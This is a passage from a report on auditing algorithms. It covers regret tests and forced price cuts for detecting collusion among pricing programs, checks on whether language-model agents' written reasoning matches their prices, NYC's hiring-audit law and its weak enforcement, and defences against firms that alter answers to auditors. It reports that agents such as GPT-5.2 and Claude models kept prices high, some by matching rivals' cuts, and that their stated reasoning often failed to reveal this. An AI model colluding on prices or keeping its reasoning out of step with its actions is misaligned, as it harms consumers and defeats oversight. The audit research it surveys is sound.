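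where σ is a list of replacements. It might change every 1.70 to 1.57 and leave every other price alone. This is the quantity that the no-swap-regret programs described earlier keep close to zero.

An example from Hartline and colleagues shows why the auditor needs calibrated regret, the stronger measure. Two sellers offer rival products, and buyers value each product at anywhere from zero to $1, with every amount equally likely. One seller has a cost of 10 cents and can recognise buyers who value neither product at more than 50 cents. It charges them 30 cents and charges everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. It earns an average of 17.8 cents per buyer, including those who buy nothing. The best single price, about 52 cents, would have earned 17.7 cents, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. But if it had kept the 30-cent price and replaced 66 cents with 60, it would have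 earned 19.1 cents. Its profit from recognising the low-value buyers offsets what it loses by not competing for the others, so only calibrated regret detects the lack of competition.

The weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even when neither seller has special information. In their 2025 refinement of the test, Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller uses a common type of learning program and the other manipulates it. Both charge more than the competitive price for a substantial share of the time and earn higher profits than they would under competition, yet each seller's best-in-hindsight regret shrinks to zero. This can't happen if both sellers have low calibrated regret.

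The regret test can also detect high prices that sellers maintain without threats. The seller that picked random prices against a no-regret program would fail the test, because it could often have earned more by undercutting its rival's actual price.

But the same feature makes the test stricter than current law. The regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller that keeps its price at 1.70 because a cut would start a price war has positive regret, even if the cut would have lost money in the long run. Hartline and colleagues count this as collusion, whereas US courts consider it lawful if the sellers have no agreement. A regulator would need a new rule to penalise a seller for failing the test, but could still use the test to inform an investigation under existing law.

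### The data that a regret test needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which the program chose each possible price, but not the program's code or the prices of the seller's rivals. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If a program charges 1.57 in a random 5% of rounds, the auditor estimates what average sales would have been had it always charged 1.57 by multiplying the sales in those rounds by 20, counting zero for every other round, and averaging over all rounds. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for error is no more than twice the target level.

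The 2024 version requires the program to charge every possible price at least occasionally. Hartline and colleagues show how to add this experimentation to an existing program, though it reduces profit somewhat. The 2025 version allows a seller to avoid some prices, but the auditor then makes the assumption about them that is least favourable to the seller. Since a higher price shouldn't increase sales, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price that the program might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

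This protects against sellers that hide their regret by never experimenting, but it can also fail honest sellers with steady prices. A seller that has always charged the competitive price of 1.47 would usually fail, because the auditor would assume that 1.46 would have attracted every customer and that 1.57 would have lost none. Either assumption would make 1.47 look like a mistake.

The guarantee also needs a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues prove that the test is reliable once the number of rounds reaches

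*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/*m* + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest price, *r* the target regret, *m* the lowest probability of any price the program uses, and α the accepted chance of error. With 15 prices up to 2, each used at least 1% of the time, and a 5% chance of error, a target of 0.008 would be low enough to flag the sellers at 1.70. The formula then requires about 2.6 trillion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and in a simulation with a million rounds the estimates were accurate enough to be useful. At one price change a minute, a million rounds would still take almost two years. Hartline and colleagues accept that the test is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

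A seller can also fail the test because its program is bad at finding profitable prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, because better programs are easy to obtain and a business has no good reason to avoid them. That is reasonable for a large online retailer, but less so for a small shop that rarely changes its prices. Conversely, Xu and colleagues argue that their matched bids could pass a regret test. Honest bidders already have some regret because their bids vary for reasons an auditor can't explain, and in simulations the matching did not increase that regret.

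### Unknown costs

The calculation of regret at 1.70 assumed that the auditor knew each unit cost 1. In this market, a seller's most profitable price satisfies

(*p* − *c*)(1 − *q*) = 0.25,

where *p* is the price, *c* the cost and *q* the seller's sales. When both sellers charge 1.70, each sells 0.435, so the equation holds if *c* is 1.70 − 0.25/0.565, or about 1.26. A seller with that cost would earn 0.191 at 1.70 and only 0.175 at 1.57. It would have no regret, because 1.70 would be the competitive price.

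The two cases have identical prices and sales, so an auditor who knows only that the cost is between 1.00 and 1.30 can't tell whether the sellers are competing. The regret test uses whichever cost in that range gives a seller the lowest regret, so both sellers pass. If the auditor knew the cost was between 0.95 and 1.05, regret would be at least 0.011 and a strict enough test would fail them.

Hartline and colleagues found that a seller can pass the test while prices are above the competitive level, even if no one tries to deceive the auditor. They ran two Q-learning programs with true costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although competition would have produced 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, double the researchers' example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30.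 The seller would therefore pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible, even though the seller had given its program the correct cost.

Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, or requiring pricing software to log the costs that its users enter. A log would help when sellers have to enter a cost anyway. But for a hotel room or an airline seat, the relevant cost includes the lost chance of selling it later to someone who will pay more, which doesn't appear on any invoice. That cost may be so uncertain that a seller could justify almost any price.

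### Forcing a price cut

A price record also doesn't show what would have happened if a seller had changed its price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) turns the forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues used into an audit that also works for language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next.

The auditor pauses a running market and copies everything in it, including each agent's history and notes. The auditor then forces an agent in one copy to cut its price for a single period, usually by 10%, and leaves the other copy unchanged. Both copies continue with the same random numbers, so any later difference should come from the cut. For example, both agents might be charging 1.81 when one is forced to charge 1.63. The rival's response is 1 if it matches the full cut by also charging 1.63 in the next period, and 0 if it stays at 1.81.

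Even a seller that cares only about its current profit will lower its price when a rival does, so a response above 0 isn't enough to show retaliation. Tran and Yu calculate that in the test market, such a seller would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. They count agents as enforcing high prices if the response is larger than this and the cut doesn't increase the profit of the agent that made it. They measure that agent's gain or loss over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods.

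They used several controls to check the method:

- Agents that they had told to punish price cuts did respond strongly. So did Q-learning programs, which cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the rival had.
- Agents that they had told to consider only the current period had no reason to punish, so their responses show what the method finds without retaliation.
- Multiplying all prices and costs by ten should make no difference to a seller that understands its market. If the collusion index changes, the agent is probably following a habit about numbers.
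- Pairs of copies with no forced cut should behave identically. Models on the researchers' own computers gave the same answer 94% to 98% of the time, but OpenAI's models, which they used over the internet, did so only 23% to 45% of the time. This makes the results for OpenAI's models less precise.

The controls also complicate the usual account of Q-learning. When Tran and Yu forced one program to raise its price by 10%, its rival cut its own price sharply, just as it did when the first program cut its price. The programs seem to respond this way to any departure from the usual prices, including one that helps the rival. This still makes a price cut unprofitable, but it is not a targeted punishment for cheating.

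### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu got the most useful result by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, to earn higher profits. They trained some copies against a rival that always repeated the copy's last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained model with itself. The table shows one training run of each kind and gives the effect of a price cut as a multiple of one period's competitive profit.

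| Training rival | Price both charge | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0 | Gains 0.39 |
| Often undercut the model | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 1 | Loses 0.18 |

A price screen or a collusion index would give the same result for both pairs. But in the first pair, either seller could have cut its price and kept the extra profit. The model had learned to avoid cuts because the rival it trained against would have matched them, but it never learned to respond to a rival's cuts. In the second pair, the model had learned to match its rival's cuts, which happened to make cutting unprofitable when it faced a copy of itself.

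The right remedy depends on why prices are high. A competitor that experiments with lower prices could do well if other sellers charge high prices merely out of habit, but it would gain little if they match every cut. In that case, a regulator might need to change how the pricing programs respond to each other.

Enforcement was weak, though. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutting rival enforced their high prices. In the pairs that matched cuts, a cut of up to 5% from 2.00 still raised the cutting seller's profit, because matching it brought both sellers closer to the monopoly price of 1.92, but cuts of 20% lost money.

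Tran and Yu also found that Q-learning programs in a simulated securities market held back their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but nothing enforced this restraint. When one program was made to trade more aggressively, the other never reacted, and the first made more money. This supports the "artificial stupidity" explanation for the high profits of trading programs.

### Language models that have only been prompted

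Most claims that language models collude come from studies of models that received instructions but no training in the market. Tran and Yu tested nine such models as pricing agents and found retaliation in only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Six of the models used Tran and Yu's own instructions. Their prices ranged from a little above the competitive level to well above the monopoly level, but for most, the price index changed when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten. Mistral-7B's index fell from 0.75 to 0.09. One larger model, Qwen3-32B, did respond to some price cuts more strongly than a seller maximising its current profit would. But it responded just as strongly when told to ignore future periods, so an attempt to avoid a price war can't explain the response.

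The other three models received the instructions that Fish and colleagues had used with GPT-4. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, charged close to the competitive price and did not retaliate. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut almost exactly, with an average response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximises its current profit. When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 to consider only the current period, its response fell to 0.45.

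This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 responds strategically to price cuts, but weaker evidence that it maintains a cartel. Only two of its eight sessions settled at stable prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. Its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive profit, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the results were too variable to show whether cutting prices was profitable. In the two high-price sessions, the rival again matched cuts in full, although Tran and Yu chose to retest these sessions because of their prices.

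Fish and colleagues' finding that language models can charge high prices without instructions to collude still stands, since Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4. But Tran and Yu's results weaken part of the evidence that GPT-4 kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Fish and colleagues had found that one agent's price tended to follow the other's previous price. Tran and Yu found a relationship twice as strong in gpt-oss-20b when they told it to ignore the future, yet forced price cuts showed that it wasn't retaliating. Prices that follow each other are therefore poor evidence of punishment, even in a controlled simulation. The results for GPT-5.2 give some support to the punishment explanation, since this newer model did retaliate with the same instructions.

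A forced price cut can also mislead an auditor. Agents might ignore a one-period cut but punish a longer or larger one. A seller might lose from a single cut but gain from a longer series of price changes, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for most Q-learning programs. An auditor who finds no retaliation has not shown that prices are competitive.

A real market is also much harder to copy than a simulation, because the auditor would need every competitor's program and a model of how customers behave. Tran and Yu suggest testing a program in a replica of its market, or making real price cuts in some markets and comparing those markets with similar ones where prices stay the same. A petrol chain, for example, could cut prices at randomly chosen stations. The auditor would still need to know how much of the cut an ordinary competitor would match. In the test market, it would match less than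 half, so a full match is suspicious. But where nearly all drivers buy from the cheapest station, an ordinary competitor might match the whole cut.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before choosing a price, and an auditor could search that reasoning for plans to avoid competition. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined whether such reasoning is accurate and whether its accuracy helps identify models that charge high prices. They ran nine models in the two-firm test market and eight of them in a three-firm version, for 300 rounds each time.

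For the two-firm market, Lee and Park had another language model list the causes and effects each agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the agent's own. They compared this list with patterns in the numbers, mainly by checking whether past values of one quantity helped to predict another. For three firms, they compared the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped to predict the agent's own. Each comparison gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the stated and observed links agree completely, but the methods are too different for the two scores to be compared.

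| Model | Collusion index, two firms | Accuracy, two firms | Collusion index, three firms | Accuracy, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

The four models not shown also had negative indices, so they earned less than they would have by competing. Accuracy had no clear relationship with the collusion index in either market. GPT-5 had the most accurate reasoning in both markets and still earned more than the competitive profit. In the two-firm market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama had almost the same accuracy score, but Claude's profits were close to a monopolist's and Llama's were far below the competitive level.

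An agent that keeps prices high may accurately describe how it does so. An agent might write, for example, that it will match its rival's price because that price affects its own profit. That description could be true of either competition or collusion, so an auditor who looks only for false or missing explanations would have no reason to investigate.

Lee and Park also compared each agent's stated intentions with its prices. They classified its reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral by keywords, and its prices by whether they were below, above or close to the rival's previous price. The Claude models, which were among the most collusive, were also the most consistent. When their reasoning was cooperative, their prices were too. The price measure is crude, because it counts two agents that match each other at the monopoly price as neutral.

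Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't detect collusion on its own, but their results for Claude suggest that it can sometimes help. Someone who looked for cooperative plans in Claude's reasoning, ignoring its overall accuracy, would have found them. Mistral 7B is a better example of a case that a reader would miss, because it earned slightly more than the competitive profit but its reasoning contained no cooperative language. Lee and Park measured how well reasoning matched behaviour. They did not test whether human or automated readers could pick out the collusive agents, so their results don't show how many such readers would find.

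Tran and Yu found that talk about retaliation is also unreliable. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts. Some other models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate. In one of GPT-5.2's high-price sessions, an agent's plan included "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium" and matching cuts. When Tran and Yu gave the model the same plan but told it to consider only the current period, its response to cuts averaged 0.40, about the same as an ordinary competitor's. An auditor therefore needs to check whether an agent acts on its plan.

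*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade securities, ranks an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of audit evidence, below logs of its actions, repeat runs with the same inputs, and records held by an exchange or broker. An auditor of a pricing agent would similarly need the agent's inputs, exact model version, instructions and actual prices to check its explanation. Some developers hide their models' full reasoning, so the auditor may see only a short note.

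### Comparing the four tests

The table covers separate pricing programs. An auditor could combine several of these tests on the same market, for example by screening prices first and then forcing price cuts in a replica.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly flags | Could it run on a live market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price screen | Prices over time, and enough data on costs and demand to interpret them | Stable or parallel prices without an obvious cause | Misses coordination that looks competitive; flags shared changes in cost or demand | Yes |
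| Regret test | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a narrow range for its cost | Prices that the seller could profitably change, with or without retaliation | Misses high prices that a higher cost would justify; flags poor pricing and too little experimentation | Yes, if the program experiments and keeps records, but it may need years of data |
| Forced price cut | A copy of the market and its programs, and an estimate of how an ordinary competitor would respond | Retaliation that makes a price cut unprofitable | Misses high prices without retaliation, and punishment reserved for longer or larger cuts | Only through a replica, or real price cuts in some of several similar markets |
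| Reading the reasoning | The agent's full written reasoning, and its prices for comparison | Stated plans to avoid competition | Misses plans that the agent doesn't write down; flags threats that it never carries out | Yes, if the developer reveals the reasoning and the seller keeps it |

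## Audits that depend on the audited firm for data and access

Most of the tests described so far need something that the audited firm controls, such as applicant records, sales data or a working copy of its program. Even a law that requires audits can let the firm decide much of what an auditor sees. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is a well-studied example. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it.

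### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool for a job in New York City unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

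The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains the details in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The summary must describe the data and give each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, along with the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer can keep the rest of the audit private. This law also lets it keep using the tool however low the ratios are, although other discrimination laws still apply.

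In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that chooses whom to interview by giving a résumé score 40% of the weight, and education and experience 30% each, needs an audit. Another that gives the same score 30% and experience 40% doesn't, and applicants can't tell which of the two they are applying to.

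The auditor normally uses records of the tool's decisions about real candidates, which can come from several employers and different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The city sets no minimum contribution, so the pooled figures can hide one employer's results, just as pymetrics' combined figures hid disparities at individual positions.

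If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the city requires only an explanation of where that data came from. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city does not allow auditors to infer an applicant's race, although the criteria for the 2025 pymetrics audit would have permitted it.

### What employers published

About five months after enforcement of the law began, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers may have broken the law or may not have used a tool it covers. An outsider can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

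Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low impact ratio on a company's own website could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit. If some employers keep unfavorable audits private, the published audits will look better than the full set.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough review of the audits that employers published. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central list. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

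At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure and the earlier study's finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8 can both be true, because an audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, then 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involve race, alone or combined with sex.

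Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same result, whatever the real tool does. Several companies that used HireVue's software, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job.

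The median also hides differences at the cutoffs employers use. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, it interviews 14% of the men and 6% of the women. The ratio at that cutoff is 0.43, but the published audit would not show it.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants passed, and *x* other applicants did not give their race, the group's true rate lies between

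*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose 50 of 100 Black applicants passed, 50 other applicants did not give their race, and the most-selected group had a pass rate of 50%. The pass rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33%, if all 50 of the others were Black and failed, to 67%, if they were all Black and passed. The impact ratio would then range from 0.67 to 1.33. By the same calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8.

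That figure describes an extreme case, in which everyone with missing data belongs to the same group and fails. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could easily narrow the range, since the tool records whether each of these people passed. In the example, if 25 of the 50 passed, at most 25 unidentified Black applicants could have failed, and the lowest possible ratio would rise to 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report these results.

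### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the two years to June 2025. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. The department also found only one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 in the same audits.

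These were potential violations that nobody had fully investigated, and some companies may have had more than one. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so the review couldn't have found an employer that should have published an audit and didn't.

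The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, since applicants rarely know how an employer weighs a score and most of the test calls were misrouted.

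Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division for data-heavy investigations, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead to more audits, but the law would still let employers use pooled data and decide how much weight to give a score.

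### What each level of access can answer

Local Law 144 doesn't specify what access an auditor must have, and most published audits didn't report what access their auditors had. The table compares the main possibilities.

| What the firm provides | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Whether changing a name or a rival's price changes the answer; pass rates for the auditor's own test cases | How real applicants or customers fare; how the system reaches its answers |
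| Data and logs | Selection rates for real applicants; a seller's regret, if its costs are known | Whether the records are complete; what caused a disparity |
| The model, its code and its training data | Whether race is an input; what the developers trained the model to predict; how the results change if they train it differently | How real applicants fare, unless the firm also provides records; whether it uses the same model in practice |

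To decide whether a hiring tool causes an unlawful disparity, an auditor would often need the model, the records, and evidence of how well people do the job. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a way to give auditors more access without exposing trade secrets. The firm would let auditors run any test they liked on the model through a remote connection, but not copy its internal values.

Firms can also provide documents about their systems. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues disregard such documents in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) because an outside auditor can't verify them, and treat only the system's answers to the auditor's own queries as reliable evidence. This is too strict for some purposes, since a document in which a firm admits using postcodes as an input is useful even if nobody can check the rest of it. But an auditor should be wary of clearing a firm on the basis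 of its own account.

Access to a model's outputs is of limited use without realistic test cases, and few auditors have enough of these. A single employer or charity might hold only a few hundred suitable applications, mostly from one kind of applicant. Biswas and colleagues propose that several auditors query the same model separately and share only four numbers: how many people they tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a favourable answer. Adding up these counts gives the same overall gap between the groups as one large audit would, without anyone revealing an applicant's details.

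This approach is vulnerable to participants who invent their counts to protect the firm. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 23 percentage points, two dishonest participants were enough to make the model appear fair. The proposed remedy limits how many queries each auditor can report in a round and gives less weight to an auditor whose reports don't fit its earlier ones. In tests on two language models, this prevented clearly unfair models from passing even when 49% of participants were dishonest. It was less reliable for models close to the fairness threshold, where a small error can change the verdict.

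### An audit that the company paid for

The 2020 audit of pymetrics gave outsiders far more access than most auditors get. Under its contract with Northeastern University, the company paid the university $104,465. Pymetrics could read the report 30 days before publication but could not edit it. If the findings were negative, it could use that time to start fixing the problems and have the report mention the fixes. Wilson and colleagues, who carried out the audit, say the university received all the money before delivering the findings, so that pymetrics couldn't make payment depend on a good result.

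Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, the working files from seven completed client projects and the full data for one of them. The auditors confirmed that the fairness check worked as described and also examined how the staff handled finished models. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias, but the employee had to answer more than 100 questions and a colleague had to review the answers. An auditor who saw only the model's outputs couldn't have discovered that the software allowed this or that the staff had a review process.

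When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled in the median result for all players. The patterns of missing results differed between racial groups, so the substitution could have distorted the fairness check. Wilson and colleagues filled the gaps in several other ways, and the model still passed at the cutoffs pymetrics normally used.

The auditors and the company had agreed on the limits of the audit in advance. The auditors would not test combinations of race and sex or question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use or whether the games predict job performance, a question they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists.

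The audit left out models in use, which mattered because Bommasani and colleagues later found disparities among real applicants. The two results are compatible, because the audit examined whether pymetrics properly checked its models on a reference group before release, while the later study examined outcomes for actual applicants. An employer that read only that pymetrics had "passed" could easily have assumed that the audit covered both.

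Pymetrics's auditors had to trust the company to some extent. Pymetrics chose the client projects and said it had picked five of them at random. The auditors assumed that the code and data they received were what the company really used, and partly checked this by watching an employee train and release a model. It was reasonable to assume good faith from a company that had volunteered for a public audit, but a regulator investigating an unwilling firm would need stronger assurance.

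### Protecting an audit against altered answers

A firm that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from those of ordinary users. The auditor can guard against this by including some queries whose normal answers it already knows, for example from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the firm alters one of these answers, the auditor will notice.

Suppose the firm alters *m* of *n* answers, the auditor includes *k* check cases, and *q* is the chance that the firm does not recognise a check case. The chance of detecting the deception is

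1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a model trained on the records of criminal defendants. The model's rate of positive predictions differed by 16.4 percentage points between racial groups, and the audit allowed a gap of half that size. To pass, the firm would have to alter at least 39 of 1,389 answers. If *q* is 80%, each check case has a chance of 0.8 × 39 / 1,389, or about 2.25%, of exposing the firm. With 50 check cases, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9775⁵⁰, or 68%.

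The main difficulty is finding out independently what answers the system normally gives. This takes little effort for a public chatbot, but for a hiring tool, the auditor would have to submit fictitious applications or find real applicants willing to share their results. With a language model whose answers vary from one run to the next, the auditor would also have to repeat each check case to distinguish deception from ordinary variation.

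Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit's test cases in a larger set agreed on by the auditor and the firm. The firm answers every case in the set and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random sample of cases and looks up the firm's answers using private information retrieval, which lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no more of the firm's answers than in an ordinary audit.

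Because the firm doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to make the whole set look fairer. In the same example, the larger set had 2,778 cases, and the researchers assumed the firm would alter 156 answers, enough to eliminate the gap. The table gives the resulting chance of detection.

| Check cases | Firm knows the test cases | Test cases hidden in a larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
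| 20 | 37% | 60% |
| 50 | 68% | 90% |

The last column probably overstates the benefit, because 156 is a cautious number of changes and fewer could work. By a standard statistical approximation, about 94 changes would give the firm an 80% chance of passing, and 50 check cases would then expose it 75% of the time. If we also count the one audit in five that the firm would fail anyway, the chance of catching it is about 80%. That is better than 68%, but adding check cases makes more difference than hiding the test cases. Neither helps much when one group is small. In another of the researchers' examples, the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, and 50 check cases exposed the firm less than 3% of the time even when the test cases were hidden.

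Retrieving the answers took under four seconds in the largest test. The firm has to answer many more cases than the auditor reads, but this takes little computation for most models. It is harder to ensure that a regulator can make the firm take part and that the agreed set of cases resembles the people the system judges. The firm also knows the whole set, so it could treat those cases better than it treats real users. The auditor guards against this with check cases taken from ordinary use.

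Cryptographic proofs can reduce how much an auditor has to trust the firm. A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data or model behind it. Godinot and colleagues describe versions that prove a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint, or that a system's decisions were fair for the data it received in use. These proofs require the firm's active cooperation and can take a lot of computation, especially for large models. A proof about one model also doesn't show how real users are treated unless the auditor can confirm that the same model makes decisions about them.

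Hidden test cases and check cases protect audits that query a system, but auditors under Local Law 144 mostly rely on records of past decisions. Neither defence would catch an employer that left some rejected applicants out of those records. An auditor could test for this by asking a random sample of applicants what happened to their applications, then checking whether those applicants appear in the records.

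### Other laws on audits and data access

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that screens job applicants or targets job advertisements as high-risk. Its developers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in logging. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these rules from August 2 of that year to December 2, 2027. Godinot and colleagues include the Act among laws that increasingly require outside assessments, but it lets developers of hiring software assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation and, in limited circumstances, the source code, so an outside check will depend on whether they use these powers.

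Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required many employers to assess their hiring systems for discrimination risk every year, but legislators delayed it and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when an automated system is involved and giving those the system rejects an explanation and a chance of human review. These measures could help an individual applicant correct a mistake, but they won't produce the group comparisons that reveal disparate impact.

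The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders stronger rights, but only over online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study risks to the public, including discrimination. The data can still arrive late or contain errors, as Godinot and colleagues note from earlier projects with Facebook and TikTok. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A researcher could use these rights to study who sees job advertisements on Facebook, but not to obtain applicant records from a hiring vendor such as Workday.

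## Monitoring after release and remedies that do not depend on detection

A hiring tool can pass an audit in January and fail the same audit in June even if nobody has altered it, because different people are applying. Vendors also replace the language models inside their tools, and the new model may favour different applicants. Pricing programs often keep learning while they trade. A test of a Q-learning program on its first day would find little wrong, because such programs reach high prices only after many rounds. The program's prices can change again when a new rival enters the market or an existing rival updates its own program.

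### A tool that learns from its own decisions

A system can also change because its own decisions become its training data. Suppose equal numbers of white and Black applicants with equal qualifications apply for a job, and a screening tool initially selects 40% of each group for interviews. Recruiters then hire 50% of the white interviewees and 45% of the Black interviewees. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

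At the end of each year, the vendor retrains the tool to predict whom the employer hired, and anyone the tool screened out counts as not hired. The tool doesn't receive race, but its inputs include good proxies for it. Suppose that each year the tool selects people from the two groups for interviews in the same ratio as the employer hired them the year before, and the total number of interviews stays the same.

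| Year | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Impact ratio for interviews | Impact ratio for hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 42.1% | 37.9% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 44.2% | 35.8% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 46.3% | 33.7% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The recruiters' preference stays the same, but the tool learns it and sends fewer Black applicants to interview, where the recruiters apply it again. By the fourth year the tool fails the four-fifths rule. A real tool could drift faster if a cutoff widened the gap, or more slowly if its proxies were weak. The employer could prevent the drift by interviewing some applicants at random and retraining the tool on their results on a test of the work.

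### Testing continuously

With a yearly audit, the employer in this example could use the failing tool for months before anyone calculated the ratio. Testing more often would catch the problem sooner but would also produce more false alarms. If the employer runs an ordinary significance test on each month's applicants, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing all the data collected so far each month, instead of only that month's, lowers this to about 20%, but the chance keeps rising with each further test.

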